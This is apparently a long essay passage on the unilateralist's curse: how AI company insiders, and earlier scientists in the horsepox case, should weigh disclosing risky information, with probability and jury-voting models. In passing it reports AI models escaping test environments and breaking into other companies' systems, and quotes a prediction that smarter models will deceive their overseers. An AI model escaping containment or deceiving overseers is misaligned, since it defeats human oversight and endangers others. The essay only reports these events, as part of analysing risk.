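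The replies mattered for similar reasons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the warning as "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had endorsed it. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* he also found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before.

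A second insider's warning can add support to the first. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the companies are taking reckless risks, and that an insider is three times as likely to say so publicly if it is true as if it is false. One warning raises her estimate to 25%. A second, from someone who reached the same view independently, raises it to 50%. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, her estimate should stay at 25%.

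Real voices are probably somewhere in between. Lichtenberg raises the idea of an information cascade, in which people copy those who have already spoken instead of weighing their own evidence, so agreement can grow far beyond the evidence for it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company and draw on much the same experience. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that people inside the leading companies, Anthropic above all, are out of touch in ways that distort their forecasts. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan did not echo Coxon, whose posts did not mention this, so a listener could reasonably give it some weight of its own.

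A colleague who thinks a warning is exaggerated can also say so, and readers can weigh both opinions. She can say less if her reasons are confidential, as they would be for an engineer who knew of an unannounced safeguard. Still, Coxon's critics answered him within two days, and no similar reply could have made a published list of exploits harmless.

For the same reasons, an insider should be careful not to read too much into her colleagues' silence. If ninety-nine people decline to post the test record, that is some evidence that posting it is a bad idea, because they all had the same record and the same opportunity. But if they decline to resign and issue a warning, some may have thought it unwise, while others may have expected nobody to listen or been unable to afford it. Coxon told TIME that people stayed in their jobs because of a kind of fatalism. They thought the race was happening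 anyway and the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

When a warning needs several supporters, the group has the opposite problem from the curse and is more likely to speak too little than too much. Suppose the public would believe a warning about the power grid only if the heads of all three safety teams signed it, and that V* = +1. Each head wrongly declines 15.9% of the time, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one refuses and the warning fails.

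The curse still applies, however, because employees who expect disaster are more likely to resign in public than those who are mildly uneasy, so the warnings that reach newspapers overrepresent the most worried. Lambert accepts that Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, shares his views. He still thinks the episode was very bad for the field, because it pushed opinion towards the extremes and will lead more people who favour rapid development to dismiss every safety concern. If he is right, one person did harm many others who would have preferred a quieter debate.

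Coxon talked the decision over with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. Their agreement makes it somewhat less likely that he alone saw a danger that wasn't there. It is weaker evidence that going public was wise, since a colleague could agree about the danger but expect the publicity to backfire, as Lambert did.

Neither Coxon nor his critics could have accurately estimated the effect beforehand. Coxon attributed the attention to timing, after a summer in which models had escaped their test environments. Lichtenberg also points to growing public opposition to data centres. A similar post in February had reached about a million people. Because past cases are such a poor guide, somebody is more likely to badly overrate a warning.

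### The Axios report of November 2026

Coxon was one named person with an opinion, whereas Mills's 24 November report, which revealed information about unreleased models, drew on more than two dozen sources. A reader who can't identify those sources has to rely on their number and on Mills's judgment of them.

Much of what they told Mills was opinion, including their doubts about executives' motives and about whether anyone could control the strongest models. Several thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An outsider could have held any of these views, though with less experience to base them on.

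Only insiders could have supplied some of the information, such as the results of internal tests and the arguments over keeping future models in-house. The companies had already made other parts public. Nolan reported that OpenAI had told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. Anthropic's mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, so competitors could learn that stronger models existed without an anonymous source.

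The test results were the most sensitive part, but Mills described them only in general terms. The account included no prompts, training recipe or description of how any model had got out, so an attacker could copy little from it. A company could still object that its staff had broken their promises of confidentiality, but that objection concerns the employment contract, not the risk to the public.

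The number of sources gives some protection against a lone misjudgment, since a claim about test results from one anonymous employee would have been easier to dismiss, but it gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose a thousand employees could talk to a reporter about something better kept quiet, with V* = −2. On average, about 23 of them would wrongly think it worth disclosing. A reader would need to know how many people could have talked but declined before treating the sources as a majority view inside the companies. Mills's sources did not all agree, which counts in the report's favour, since a reporter who found only the most alarmed employees would probably have heard a more uniform story.

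### Journalists as additional actors

When an insider gives information to a journalist, the journalist and her editors can also publish it. Bostrom and colleagues use the media as an example of a field where unilateralist situations arise regularly. Several outlets may know the name of a murder suspect the police have not yet charged, or hold secret documents of the kind Edward Snowden leaked. Each outlet weighs the public interest against the harm, and the information becomes public if even one decides to publish. The more journalists have the information, the more likely it is to come out.

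The effect of involving a journalist depends on whether the insider could have published without one. If she could and would have, the journalist adds little risk. If she is unsure and gives a journalist the record only for advice, she has added another person who can publish alone. When ten employees know about a disclosure with V* = −2, there is a 21% chance that at least one publishes it by mistake. If they brief ten journalists who judge as well as they do and make independent errors, the chance rises to 37%.

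An editor can also act as a check if the insider will not publish alone. Suppose the hundred employees of the power-grid company are willing to leak the test record but not to post it themselves, and only one outlet would consider it. The record then comes out only if at least one employee and the outlet's editor both misjudge it. With V* = −2, the chance of that is about 2%, instead of 90%. But a leaker whom one editor turns down can try another, and only one editor has to agree. With ten outlets the chance rises to 18.5%, and with a hundred it is 81%.

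These figures treat editors' errors as independent of the insiders', which is generous. An editor usually learns the context from the person who brings the story, so she may inherit that person's mistake about, say, how quickly grid operators make repairs. She also has a commercial reason to publish before her competitors, so her estimate is partly about something other than the common good. A good reporter reduces the risk of inheriting a source's mistakes by asking the company for its account. Mills got replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

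Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his warning on his own account, but the paper could not have stopped him if its editors had thought it unwise. Social media has weakened editors' check on people willing to use their own names. That check still matters for anonymous leakers, who need an outlet to vouch for them.

Outside evaluators and regulators also add to the number of people who can disclose, but their confidentiality rules usually make them less likely to publish. An insider who wants a second opinion on the test record therefore adds less risk by taking it to an official bound by confidentiality than by taking it to a reporter.

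### Where Armstrong expects the curse to do most harm

In his 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong gave markets and diplomacy as further examples of institutions that limit the damage from the curse. A market needs entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas are in fact worthless. Armstrong thought the curse was a fair warning to each entrepreneur but a poor reason to discourage entrepreneurship. He also did not expect a single city to start cooling the planet by itself, although many could afford to. He expected countries to negotiate first, sharing their information and estimates in the process.

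Such arrangements work badly for the rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies that worried Armstrong. Society forgets rare disasters and prepares for them poorly. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended the work by citing internal reviews and the opinions of researchers with similar priorities, although these were ways of judging ordinary experiments. When a designer put lead in petrol in the 1920s, governments were not equipped to control pollution. Regulators also seldom act on a new technology in time. Armstrong was especially concerned about large technology companies, which can spread a product so widely and quickly that it becomes too popular to restrict.

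Armstrong's warning about AI covered only "future—not current—artificial intelligence". His exemption for current AI presumably no longer applies, because the systems of 2026 are much closer to what he had in mind than those of 2016. They have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and a leading safety researcher at a company that builds them puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten.

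Armstrong was writing about people who start projects, not people who disclose them, so his reply applies at least as directly to the companies as to their staff. A company that trains a more dangerous model imposes the risk on everyone, and the company least worried about the risk will tend to go first. Coxon objected to this when he wrote that such a gamble should not be "launched from a private company's Slack". The argument fits the companies imperfectly because they also compete for money. Marks said they continue because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals.

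The useful part of Armstrong's reply for disclosures is that he considers what happens after a mistake. Later trials would check his malaria drug, and a mistaken warning also has to pass through other people before it does much harm. Journalists ask for proof, other researchers contradict it, and legislators have to agree on a bill. These checks don't always work, and Lambert would say they worked badly in September 2026. But no such checks follow the release of the power-grid test record, because the first attacker to read it can use it that day.

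Weak regulation also increases the harm that silence can do. If no official will examine the power-grid model before the company releases it, nobody outside the company will catch the mistake of an employee who wrongly keeps quiet.

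## How far a lone insider should discount her own judgment

The tester who is thinking of posting the test record would like to know what the other ninety-nine employees think, but she may have no safe way to ask. Asking about it could spread the finding or alert her managers that she is considering a leak. Bostrom and colleagues point out that conferring also takes time, and that people who could all take the same action may not know who the others are. One of their remedies therefore needs no communication.

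The tester's choice matters only if nobody else is going to publish, because otherwise the record comes out whatever she does. She can therefore ask what publication would be worth if all ninety-nine of her colleagues had considered the same question and kept quiet. In that case, ninety-nine people about as sensible as she is have found the idea worse than she does. She should then have less confidence in her own favourable estimate, since it may contain the largest error.

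Following this advice is one way to comply with the principle of conformity, which is the rule that people in a unilateralist situation should reduce their chance of acting alone until the group no longer acts too often. Following the advice is equivalent to bid shading, since a careful bidder values an oil lease on the assumption that every rival valued it less.

Bostrom and colleagues also considered the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs, know each other's conclusions and trust each other's rationality. If the staff of an AI company met these conditions, they would all make the same estimate and the curse would disappear. But the tester and the former electricity engineer started from different beliefs, and neither can easily learn everyone else's honest estimate. An insider can reason from being decisive without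 knowing any particular colleague's opinion.

### A threshold that rises with the size of the group

Suppose each employee publishes only if her estimate of the value of the disclosure is above some threshold, T. If T is zero, everyone follows her own estimate and the curse operates in full. If T is very high, nobody publishes anything, however useful. The best T is the one that gives the group the highest expected value, and at that point an employee whose estimate is exactly T has no reason to prefer either choice:

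E(V* | her estimate is T, and all other estimates are below T) = 0

The best threshold is zero for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 2.49 for a hundred people. Each threshold is close to the amount by which the highest estimate in a group of that size typically exceeds the truth, so it roughly cancels the likely error of the person with the highest estimate.

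The figures depend on several assumptions. Before anyone looks at the evidence, V* follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so disclosures of this sort are as often good as bad and seldom extreme. Each person's error follows the same curve and is independent of everyone else's. Everyone knows all this and uses the same threshold.

For a hundred employees, the change in results is dramatic.

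| True value of the disclosure | Chance of release if everyone acts above 0 | Chance of release if everyone acts above 2.49 |
|---|---|---|
| V* = −2 | 90% | 0.04% |
| V* = −1 | over 99.9% | 2.4% |
| V* = +0.5 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| V* = +1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If each of a hundred employees discounts her own judgment by the right amount, the group makes almost no harmful disclosures and gives up very few good ones, because someone's estimate of a good disclosure will nearly always be high enough. An employee who holds back from a good disclosure can expect a colleague with a higher estimate to make it.

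Under these assumptions, an employee who faced many such decisions and judged each one naively would want to publish about half the time. With a threshold of 2.49, she would publish about once in 25 times. This is a severe discount, but it still allows her to act alone. Armstrong similarly argues that technology companies about to release a popular product don't have to abandon it to take the curse into account, but they shouldn't rely on their first judgment of it.

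When any one person can block an action, the same reasoning implies that people should discount their doubts. The power-grid warning needed the signatures of all three heads of safety, and when each followed her own estimate, it had about a 40% chance of failing at V* = +1. A head who is inclined to refuse should assume that the other two have already signed, since otherwise her refusal changes nothing. The best rule for three people is then to refuse only if the estimate is below −0.82, which lowers the chance of failure to 10%. However, under this rule a harmful warning with V* = −1 would get all three signatures about 8% of the time instead of 0.4%.

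Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually apply the method, because people are at best rough approximations of ideal reasoners and can seldom put a number on the value of a real decision. The tester doesn't know whether her enthusiasm for publication amounts to 1.5 or 2.5. Bostrom and colleagues add in a note to the working paper that people also deceive themselves about how well they allow for their own fallibility, so an insider who feels she has discounted her judgment enough may not have.

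Assuming that errors follow a bell curve also makes the remedy look better than it is. Under a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen, so an estimate above 2.49 is far more likely to come from a good disclosure than from a harmful one. But people sometimes misread a document completely or miss a fact that everyone else knows. If blunders of that size are common, an unusually high estimate could be the result of one, and no threshold would filter it out.

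### What a juror learns from being decisive

Political scientists had already studied the same reasoning in juries. When a verdict must be unanimous, one juror can prevent a conviction, so her vote matters only if all the other jurors vote guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent might reason that if her vote matters, everyone else has seen evidence of guilt, and so vote guilty against her own impression.

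*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who think this way. In the model, a unanimity rule can make it likely both that an innocent defendant is convicted and that a guilty one is acquitted, although the usual view is that the rule protects the innocent while acquitting more of the guilty. The chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise as the jury grows. Suppose six jurors each have evidence that is right 75% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Under a unanimity rule, a juror whose evidence points to innocence should still vote guilty about 64% of the time, and an innocent defendant has about a 15% chance of conviction. If four votes out of six were enough and everyone voted honestly, that chance would be about 4%.

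A secret within a company has the same structure. It survives only if everyone keeps quiet, so silence is like a unanimous verdict, and an employee who publishes is like a lone holdout juror. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the jury model to Bostrom and colleagues' example of scientists with an airborne HIV. It replaces the scientists' numerical estimates with a simple signal, each person's private impression that publication would be good or bad.

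### Why nobody can simply follow her own signal

Suppose publication is as likely to be good as harmful before anyone considers the evidence, and each person's signal is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. A person deciding alone should publish if her signal is favourable, since it has a 75% chance of being right.

Now suppose three people could publish and each plans to follow her own signal. If one of them has a favourable signal and assumes that she is decisive, she must also assume that the other two stayed silent, which they would do only if their signals were unfavourable. One of those signals cancels her own, and the other makes harm three times as likely as benefit. The chance that publication is good is therefore 25%, and she should keep quiet.

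The general formula, for N people whose signals are right with probability p, is

P(good | favourable signal, decisive) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(N − 2))

For two people the result is exactly 50%, because their signals cancel out. For five it is 3.6%, and for fifteen it is about one in 1.6 million. So with three or more people, anyone who expects the others to follow their own signals would do better to keep quiet. A plan in which everyone follows her own signal is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own.

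If the tester and her colleagues all reason that they should never publish, whatever their signals, she learns nothing from her colleagues' silence about what they think. She then has only her own signal to go on, which is right 75% of the time, so she should publish. But her colleagues can follow the same argument, and if they all act on it, they return to the plan that has just failed.

The post resolves the circle by letting people act with a probability between zero and one. Suppose an employee with an unfavourable signal always stays silent, while an employee with a favourable signal publishes with probability a. A colleague's silence is then weak evidence of harm, because a colleague with a favourable signal might also have stayed silent. If publication would be good, a colleague stays silent with probability 1 − pa. If it would be harmful, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)a. In equilibrium,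 the evidence from all the silent colleagues must exactly balance the employee's own favourable signal, so that she gains nothing by leaning either way:

p / (1 − p) × [(1 − pa) / (1 − (1 − p)a)]^(N − 1) = 1

If a were any higher, silence would be stronger evidence of harm and she would prefer to keep quiet. If it were any lower, silence would be weaker evidence and she would prefer to publish.

### Fifteen people with the same secret

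Imagine that only fifteen of the power-grid company's employees have the exploit details, and that the signals are right 75% of the time. The equation then becomes

3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]^14 = 1

The solution is a = 0.145, so each employee with a favourable signal publishes about 15% of the time. If publication would be harmful, the chance that at least one of the fifteen publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)^15, or about 43%. If it would be good, the chance that nobody publishes is (1 − 0.75 × 0.145)^15, or about 18%.

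| What the fifteen do | Harmful details get out | Good disclosure withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own signal | 98.7% | About one time in a billion |
| Each publishes 14.5% of the time on a favourable signal | 43% | 18% |
| One chosen person follows her signal, the rest keep quiet | 25% | 25% |
| All follow a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the chance of a harmful release, but the chance remains uncomfortably high. The post calls rational people in this position "still rather lousy" at the task. If good and harmful disclosures are equally common, the fifteen collectively decide wrongly about 30% of the time, compared with 25% if any one of them decided for all. A vote does far better than either, but it requires communication, which this remedy was meant to avoid.

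Adding more people hardly changes these figures. With a hundred employees, each one with a favourable signal should publish only 2.2% of the time, and the chance of a harmful release is still about 42%. As the group grows without limit, that chance approaches 42.3% and the chance of withholding a good disclosure approaches 19.2%. In the original curse, a harmful release becomes nearly certain as the group grows. Careful reasoning limits that risk to a level that depends on how good people's evidence is. The limits would be about 15% and 4% if signals were right 95% of the time, and about 56% and 30% if they were right only 60% of the time.

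The threshold rule performed much better with a hundred people, cutting harmful releases at V* = −1 to 2.4%. The rule did better because some people have much stronger evidence than others, and only those with the strongest evidence act. In the signal model every favourable signal is equally strong, so chance has to decide who acts. This remedy therefore suits insiders whose evidence varies widely in strength better than insiders who have all read the same short summary.

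The fifteen employees may also think one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the post, q is how probable it must be that publication is good before an employee would want it. The figures so far use q = 50%. An employee who thinks a harmful release is somewhat more than twice as bad as a wrongly kept secret would set q at 70%. If all fifteen did so, each would publish on a favourable signal only about 3.5% of the time. Harmful releases would fall to 12%, but the group would withhold good disclosures 67% of the time. If all fifteen set q above 75%, nobody would ever publish, because no single signal is that reliable.

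A low bar has the opposite effect. Suppose three insiders have signals that are right 60% of the time, and they think silence about a real danger would be nine times as bad as a mistaken alarm. An insider with a favourable signal who assumes that the other two have decided against publication puts the chance that publishing is good at 40%. That is well above her bar of 10%, so she should publish even though doing so is probably a mistake. Assuming that her choice is decisive changes an insider's beliefs about the effects of a disclosure, but she may still favour making it.

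### Deciding by lottery

A tester who literally followed the instruction to publish 14.5% of the time would draw a random number and leak the record only if it was low enough. A note in the 2013 working paper supports this in principle, absurd as it sounds. When a green light is right 75% of the time, acting on it every time gives a worse result than acting on it only some of the time, at random, and the probability of acting should fall as the group grows. There is still a good chance that somebody will act when the action is worthwhile.

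In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) models agents who have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence, and cannot communicate, so they all arrive at the same strategy. He proves that the best strategy they can share is also a Nash equilibrium. An insider who has found that strategy therefore has no reason to depart from it, as long as she expects the others to keep to it.

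Armstrong's proof implies that if the best shared strategy involves chance, one person can replace her probabilities with any others without making the expected result worse. Suppose fourteen of the fifteen employees publish 14.5% of the time when they get a favourable signal, but the tester always does. The chance of a harmful release rises from 43% to 55%, the chance of withholding a good disclosure falls from 18% to 5%, and the overall error rate stays at about 30%. If the tester never publishes, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 40%, the chance of withholding a good disclosure rises to about 20%, and the overall error rate is still about 30%.

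So the tester does no expected harm by ignoring the lottery if she is the only one who does. If everyone ignores it, the chance of a harmful release goes back to 98.7%. She cannot tell how many of the others have reasoned as she has, and people who reason alike are likely to reach the same conclusion. The result should not reassure her much unless she has some reason to think that her colleagues are more restrained than she is.

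Armstrong adds that a group might do even better if its members had different roles, and the example of one chosen person deciding for fifteen supports this. But people who cannot communicate have no obvious way to choose that person. Some roles already exist in an AI company. An insider who knows that the head of safety has the same record, and would speak up if necessary, has a better reason to keep quiet than one who relies on a hundred anonymous colleagues to draw lots.

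### Whether people reason this way

Laboratory juries provide some evidence on whether real people condition on being decisive. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each member private information about a choice that corresponded to guilt or innocence. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimous vote, and some could discuss the case before voting.

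When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of the volunteers voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence. Hardly anyone would do this by accident, and it roughly matches what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. So ordinary people can take into account the circumstances in which their vote would decide the outcome, at least when they know the size of the group and the voting rule.

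The group verdicts matched the theory less well, because juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, when the theory predicted more. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual and the group results by assuming that people sometimes choose wrongly. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction, so occasional errors make convicting an innocent defendant less likely.

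In a disclosure decision, the same errors would do harm, because one insider's mistake leads to publication, whereas a stray vote in a jury leads to an acquittal. If the fifteen employees follow the equilibrium strategy but each also has a 5% chance of publishing by mistake, whatever her signal, the chance of a harmful release rises from 43% to about 73%. A few careless insiders could therefore expose a mostly careful group to most of the curse.

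The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. But bidders have far more chance to learn than insiders do. An insider's situation is closer to the experiments of Joshua Lewis and colleagues, in which most participants discounted too little. The tester would be unwise to assume that either she or her colleagues have raised their thresholds enough.

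Jurors who can talk to each other have less need to second-guess their evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model and identifies general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in these settings, requiring unanimity is less likely to produce an error than any other voting rule. Much of the trouble in the original model therefore came from the jurors' isolation. The fifteen employees would likewise do much better to compare their evidence than to guess at what the others have.

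Employees also don't all decide at once, so the tester may wait for months and see that nobody has published the record. If she has already properly accounted for her colleagues' silence, she should not discount her judgment again when she observes it. Similarly, a juror who has already assumed that all the others vote guilty learns nothing more by watching them do it. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes a theoretical result by Dekel and Piccione (2000) that the jury model's odd predictions also hold when people vote one after another.

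### When she does not know how many could act

Every figure so far assumes that the tester knows N. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the method typically requires people to know or estimate how many others there are. The working paper adds that people in real groups have different starting beliefs and overlapping information, and are unsure how large their group is. A model can include all this, but it becomes far more complicated.

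A mistake about N, the number of people who have the record, matters a great deal. Suppose all hundred employees have it but believe that only four people do, so they use the threshold of 1 that would be right for four. At V* = −1, the chance of a harmful release is then 90%, instead of 2.4% with the right threshold. If only four people have the record but all four believe that a hundred do, they will be much too cautious, and a good disclosure with V* = +1 will stay secret 75% of the time, instead of 6% with the threshold for four.

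In this calculation, N is the number of people who could make this particular disclosure and would seriously consider it. An access list doesn't record that number, and an insider at an AI company is likely to estimate it too low or too high. She may count the names on the list and forget former employees and engineers at rival companies, or she may count everybody who received the test report, though most of them never opened it.

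If she cannot settle on a value for N, she can consider whether overestimating or underestimating it would do more harm. A harmful release of exploit details could be irreversible, so she would do better to overestimate N. Officials can check a report to a regulator before acting on it, so wrongly withholding the report may be the greater danger, and a smaller N is the safer guess.

### What colleagues' silence is worth

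The instruction to imagine that everyone else has stayed silent assumes that their silence reflects a judgment. A colleague's silence is evidence against publication if she kept quiet because she thought it would be harmful, but not if she never saw the record, never thought of publishing it, or decided that she couldn't afford to lose her job or her shares. In those cases she would have kept quiet whatever she thought of the merits of publishing.

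In a slightly changed version of the fifteen-person example, the tester has a favourable signal and none of her fourteen colleagues has published. Colleagues who know about the record, have considered disclosure and feel free to disclose would follow their own signals. The others would keep quiet whatever their signals, and the tester doesn't know which colleagues are in which group.

| Share of colleagues who would have followed their own signal | Chance that publication is good, given their silence |
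|---|---|
| All | Less than one in a million |
| Half | 2.6% |
| One in five | 39% |
| One in ten | 59% |
| None | 75% |

If only one colleague in ten was in a position to disclose, the tester's favourable signal outweighs the silence of all fourteen, and she should still publish if she regards the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If she assumed that everyone was free to act, she would be almost certain that she was wrong. Most of the discount therefore depends on why the others kept quiet, which she cannot learn from the mathematics.

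The number of colleagues who were free to publish matters more than their share. If ninety-nine others had the record and one in ten of them would have acted on a favourable signal, about ten people would have been free to publish, and none did. Their silence would still reduce the chance that publication is good to 1.6%. The chance would return to roughly even only if about two of the ninety-nine had been free. In a large company, the tester should therefore not dismiss her colleagues' silence just because most of them are afraid.

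Silence is also weaker evidence when colleagues share a source. If all fourteen had relied on one misleading briefing, their silences would amount to a single unfavourable signal, which would cancel the tester's own favourable one and leave her at 50%. In the model, every silence comes from doubt about the facts, but some colleagues may have thought publication would probably do good and kept quiet because they accept less risk than she does.

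The tester can find out some of this without mentioning a leak. She may know who took part in the tests, who argued in meetings that the company should warn grid operators, and whether those people later changed their minds or gave up. She has a strong reason to hesitate if a colleague who once favoured a warning then found a flaw in the argument, but she learns almost nothing about whether a warning would do harm from a colleague who still favours one and keeps quiet because of a family to support.

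She may also be wrong to think nobody has acted. She would know about a leaked test record, but not about a confidential report to a regulator. One of the hundred may have made such a report weeks ago, and officials may already be working with the grid operators. In that case the outcome does not depend on her as she imagines, and publishing the record could expose the weaknesses before the repairs are finished.

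## Deferring to colleagues, votes and conventions

An insider who reasons alone has to guess how many colleagues could disclose and why they have kept quiet. She could avoid much of this guessing by deferring to other people's judgment. The principle of conformity allows this because it requires people to become less likely to act alone, or to block an action alone, until the curse could be expected to disappear if everyone did the same, but Bostrom and colleagues do not prescribe a method for doing so.

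Discounting her own estimate requires the tester to change her mind about publication. Another method, which Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, only requires her to change her conduct, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". She can still believe that grid operators should hear of the danger today, and can tell her managers so every week, as long as she does not release the test record.

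The group also gains if she keeps her own opinion. If she persuaded herself to adopt her colleagues' view, the next count of opinions would include hers but would not reflect her evidence.

Lifting the curse is a modest standard, as Bostrom and colleagues show with a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person able to act follows her own estimate and everyone else does nothing. If all hundred employees followed this rule, the chance of a harmful release at V* = −2 would fall from 90% to 2.3%, because the group would go wrong only as often as one person does. The rule doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept it, but a serious proposal ought to outperform it.

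| How five people decide | Harmful disclosure gets out (V* = −1) | Good disclosure withheld (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All obey a majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

### Pooling evidence and reasons

The tester, the engineer and the manager disagree largely because each knows something the others don't. They might resolve more of their disagreement by talking for an hour than by any amount of discounting their own views in private. In the table, pooling also does better than voting, because a vote gives a weak doubt the same weight as a strong one.

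To pool what they know, the employees have to find each other and speak frankly about something that may breach their contracts. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after hearing and discussing all the relevant facts. The engineer and the tester might agree on every date in the repair schedule and still differ over how likely an attack is in the meantime.

The main difficulty is that discussing the information may disclose it. A conversation reveals little to people who already have the test record, but the tester has no reliable list of them, and the people who could best correct her are outside the company. Grid operators know their own repair schedules, but she can't ask them about this weakness without telling them it exists. Each person she briefs also adds to the number who could publish.

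She can avoid some of this by asking a narrower question. A friend at an electricity company could tell her how long his firm usually takes to fix a known software flaw, without hearing why she wants to know. His answer might change her estimate a good deal. If he knows where she works, though, he may guess the reason.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on the risks of engineered organisms, described a smaller form of consultation to MIT News. An expert who thinks of a dangerous genetic sequence could add it to a database that stops others from making it, possibly with the agreement of just one other authorised user. The expert would then share the decision without spreading the hazardous information widely.

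A similar rule would help among the hundred employees, provided each could ask only one colleague. Suppose an employee who favours publication must consult a colleague chosen at random, and publishes only if that colleague agrees. At V* = −2, the chance of a harmful release falls from 90% to about 5%. If the employee may keep asking until somebody agrees, the chance rises to 67%, the same as when any two employees can disclose together.

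### Laws and customs

People who can't confer may still share a rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear once everyone did so. Their example of a custom comes from biology. In the early 2000s, one team published a way to make a mousepox virus that overcame the animals' genetic resistance, and another built poliovirus from chemicals. Some thought these papers could help people develop biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen for papers that were especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but authors who respected it would no longer decide alone whether their papers should be published.

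People already accept existing rules, but a rule has to cover the case, and little in the law covers the power-grid finding. The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* complained in 2024 that whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Deferring to national laws also recreates the unilateralist's curse among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an action will be the one to permit it.

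The most readily available rule for the hundred employees is their confidentiality agreement. If they all obey it, they will make no harmful disclosures but also no useful ones, which leaves too few disclosures instead of too many. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the institutions people defer to may be biased, and an agreement the employer wrote is an obvious candidate for bias.

Where no suitable rule exists, people can sometimes make one. In the middle of 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they reached broad agreement on guidelines. AI insiders could copy the pause more easily than the conference, because the microbiologists could openly discuss the experiments that worried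 them, whereas the insiders would be deciding whether to disclose the information they needed to discuss.

### The horsepox paper

About fifteen years after the journals' agreement, a paper on horsepox tested that kind of screening. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built the virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. The work took about six months and $100,000, according to Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017). Horsepox does not make people ill, and Tonix, the drug company that paid for the work, hoped it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. But the same method could be used to build the smallpox virus, which the world had eradicated some forty years earlier.

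Two leading journals rejected the horsepox paper (Lentzos, 2018, *How do we control dangerous biological research?*). Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, wrote in *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (Pandora Report, 2018) that biosecurity was at least part of the reason. *PLOS One* then put the paper before a committee of its editors and outside experts, which concluded that the work used known methods and revealed nothing that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox. The committee agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, and the paper appeared in January 2018.

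A month later Lewis published his argument about the hundred scientists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Lentzos draws on it and blames American policy for leaving decisions on risky research mainly to individual researchers. The review rules would not even have applied to this experiment, since horsepox was not on the list of dangerous agents and the funding was private.

Noyce and Evans, the two scientists who did the work, see themselves quite differently. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they say they informed the World Health Organization, obtained every institutional approval they needed and commissioned a legal review. At their request, four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper before publication. An AI insider who took half of these steps before speaking to a reporter would seem very cautious.

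They consulted institutions and deferred to them, but this does not rule out the curse, because three journals considered the paper and one acceptance was enough. Suppose each journal has a five-member panel that decides by majority, so that a harmful paper with V* = −1 gets past any one panel 3.1% of the time. It would get past at least one of three panels 9% of the time, and at least one of ten 27% of the time. If one refusal bound every other journal, good papers with V* = +1 would be blocked just as often, which is the veto version of the curse. A joint panel deciding for all the journals would avoid both problems.

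Koblentz argued that the committee had reached the wrong answer. The horsepox genome has about 212,000 base pairs, the units of DNA, compared with 7,500 for polio and 13,500 for influenza, and the researchers had solved several problems to assemble it. Evans had told the World Health Organization that the work showed the same could be done with smallpox. The United States already had a safer vaccine in its stockpile. Noyce and Evans answer that skilled scientists can extract what others have already published without a blueprint, and that the work still demands advanced training and equipment that few people have.

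In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, published the same day as their reply, Inglesby (2018) still thought the benefits did not justify the risks. Unanimity on a committee does little to settle such a dispute, because all its members can share the same mistaken premise.

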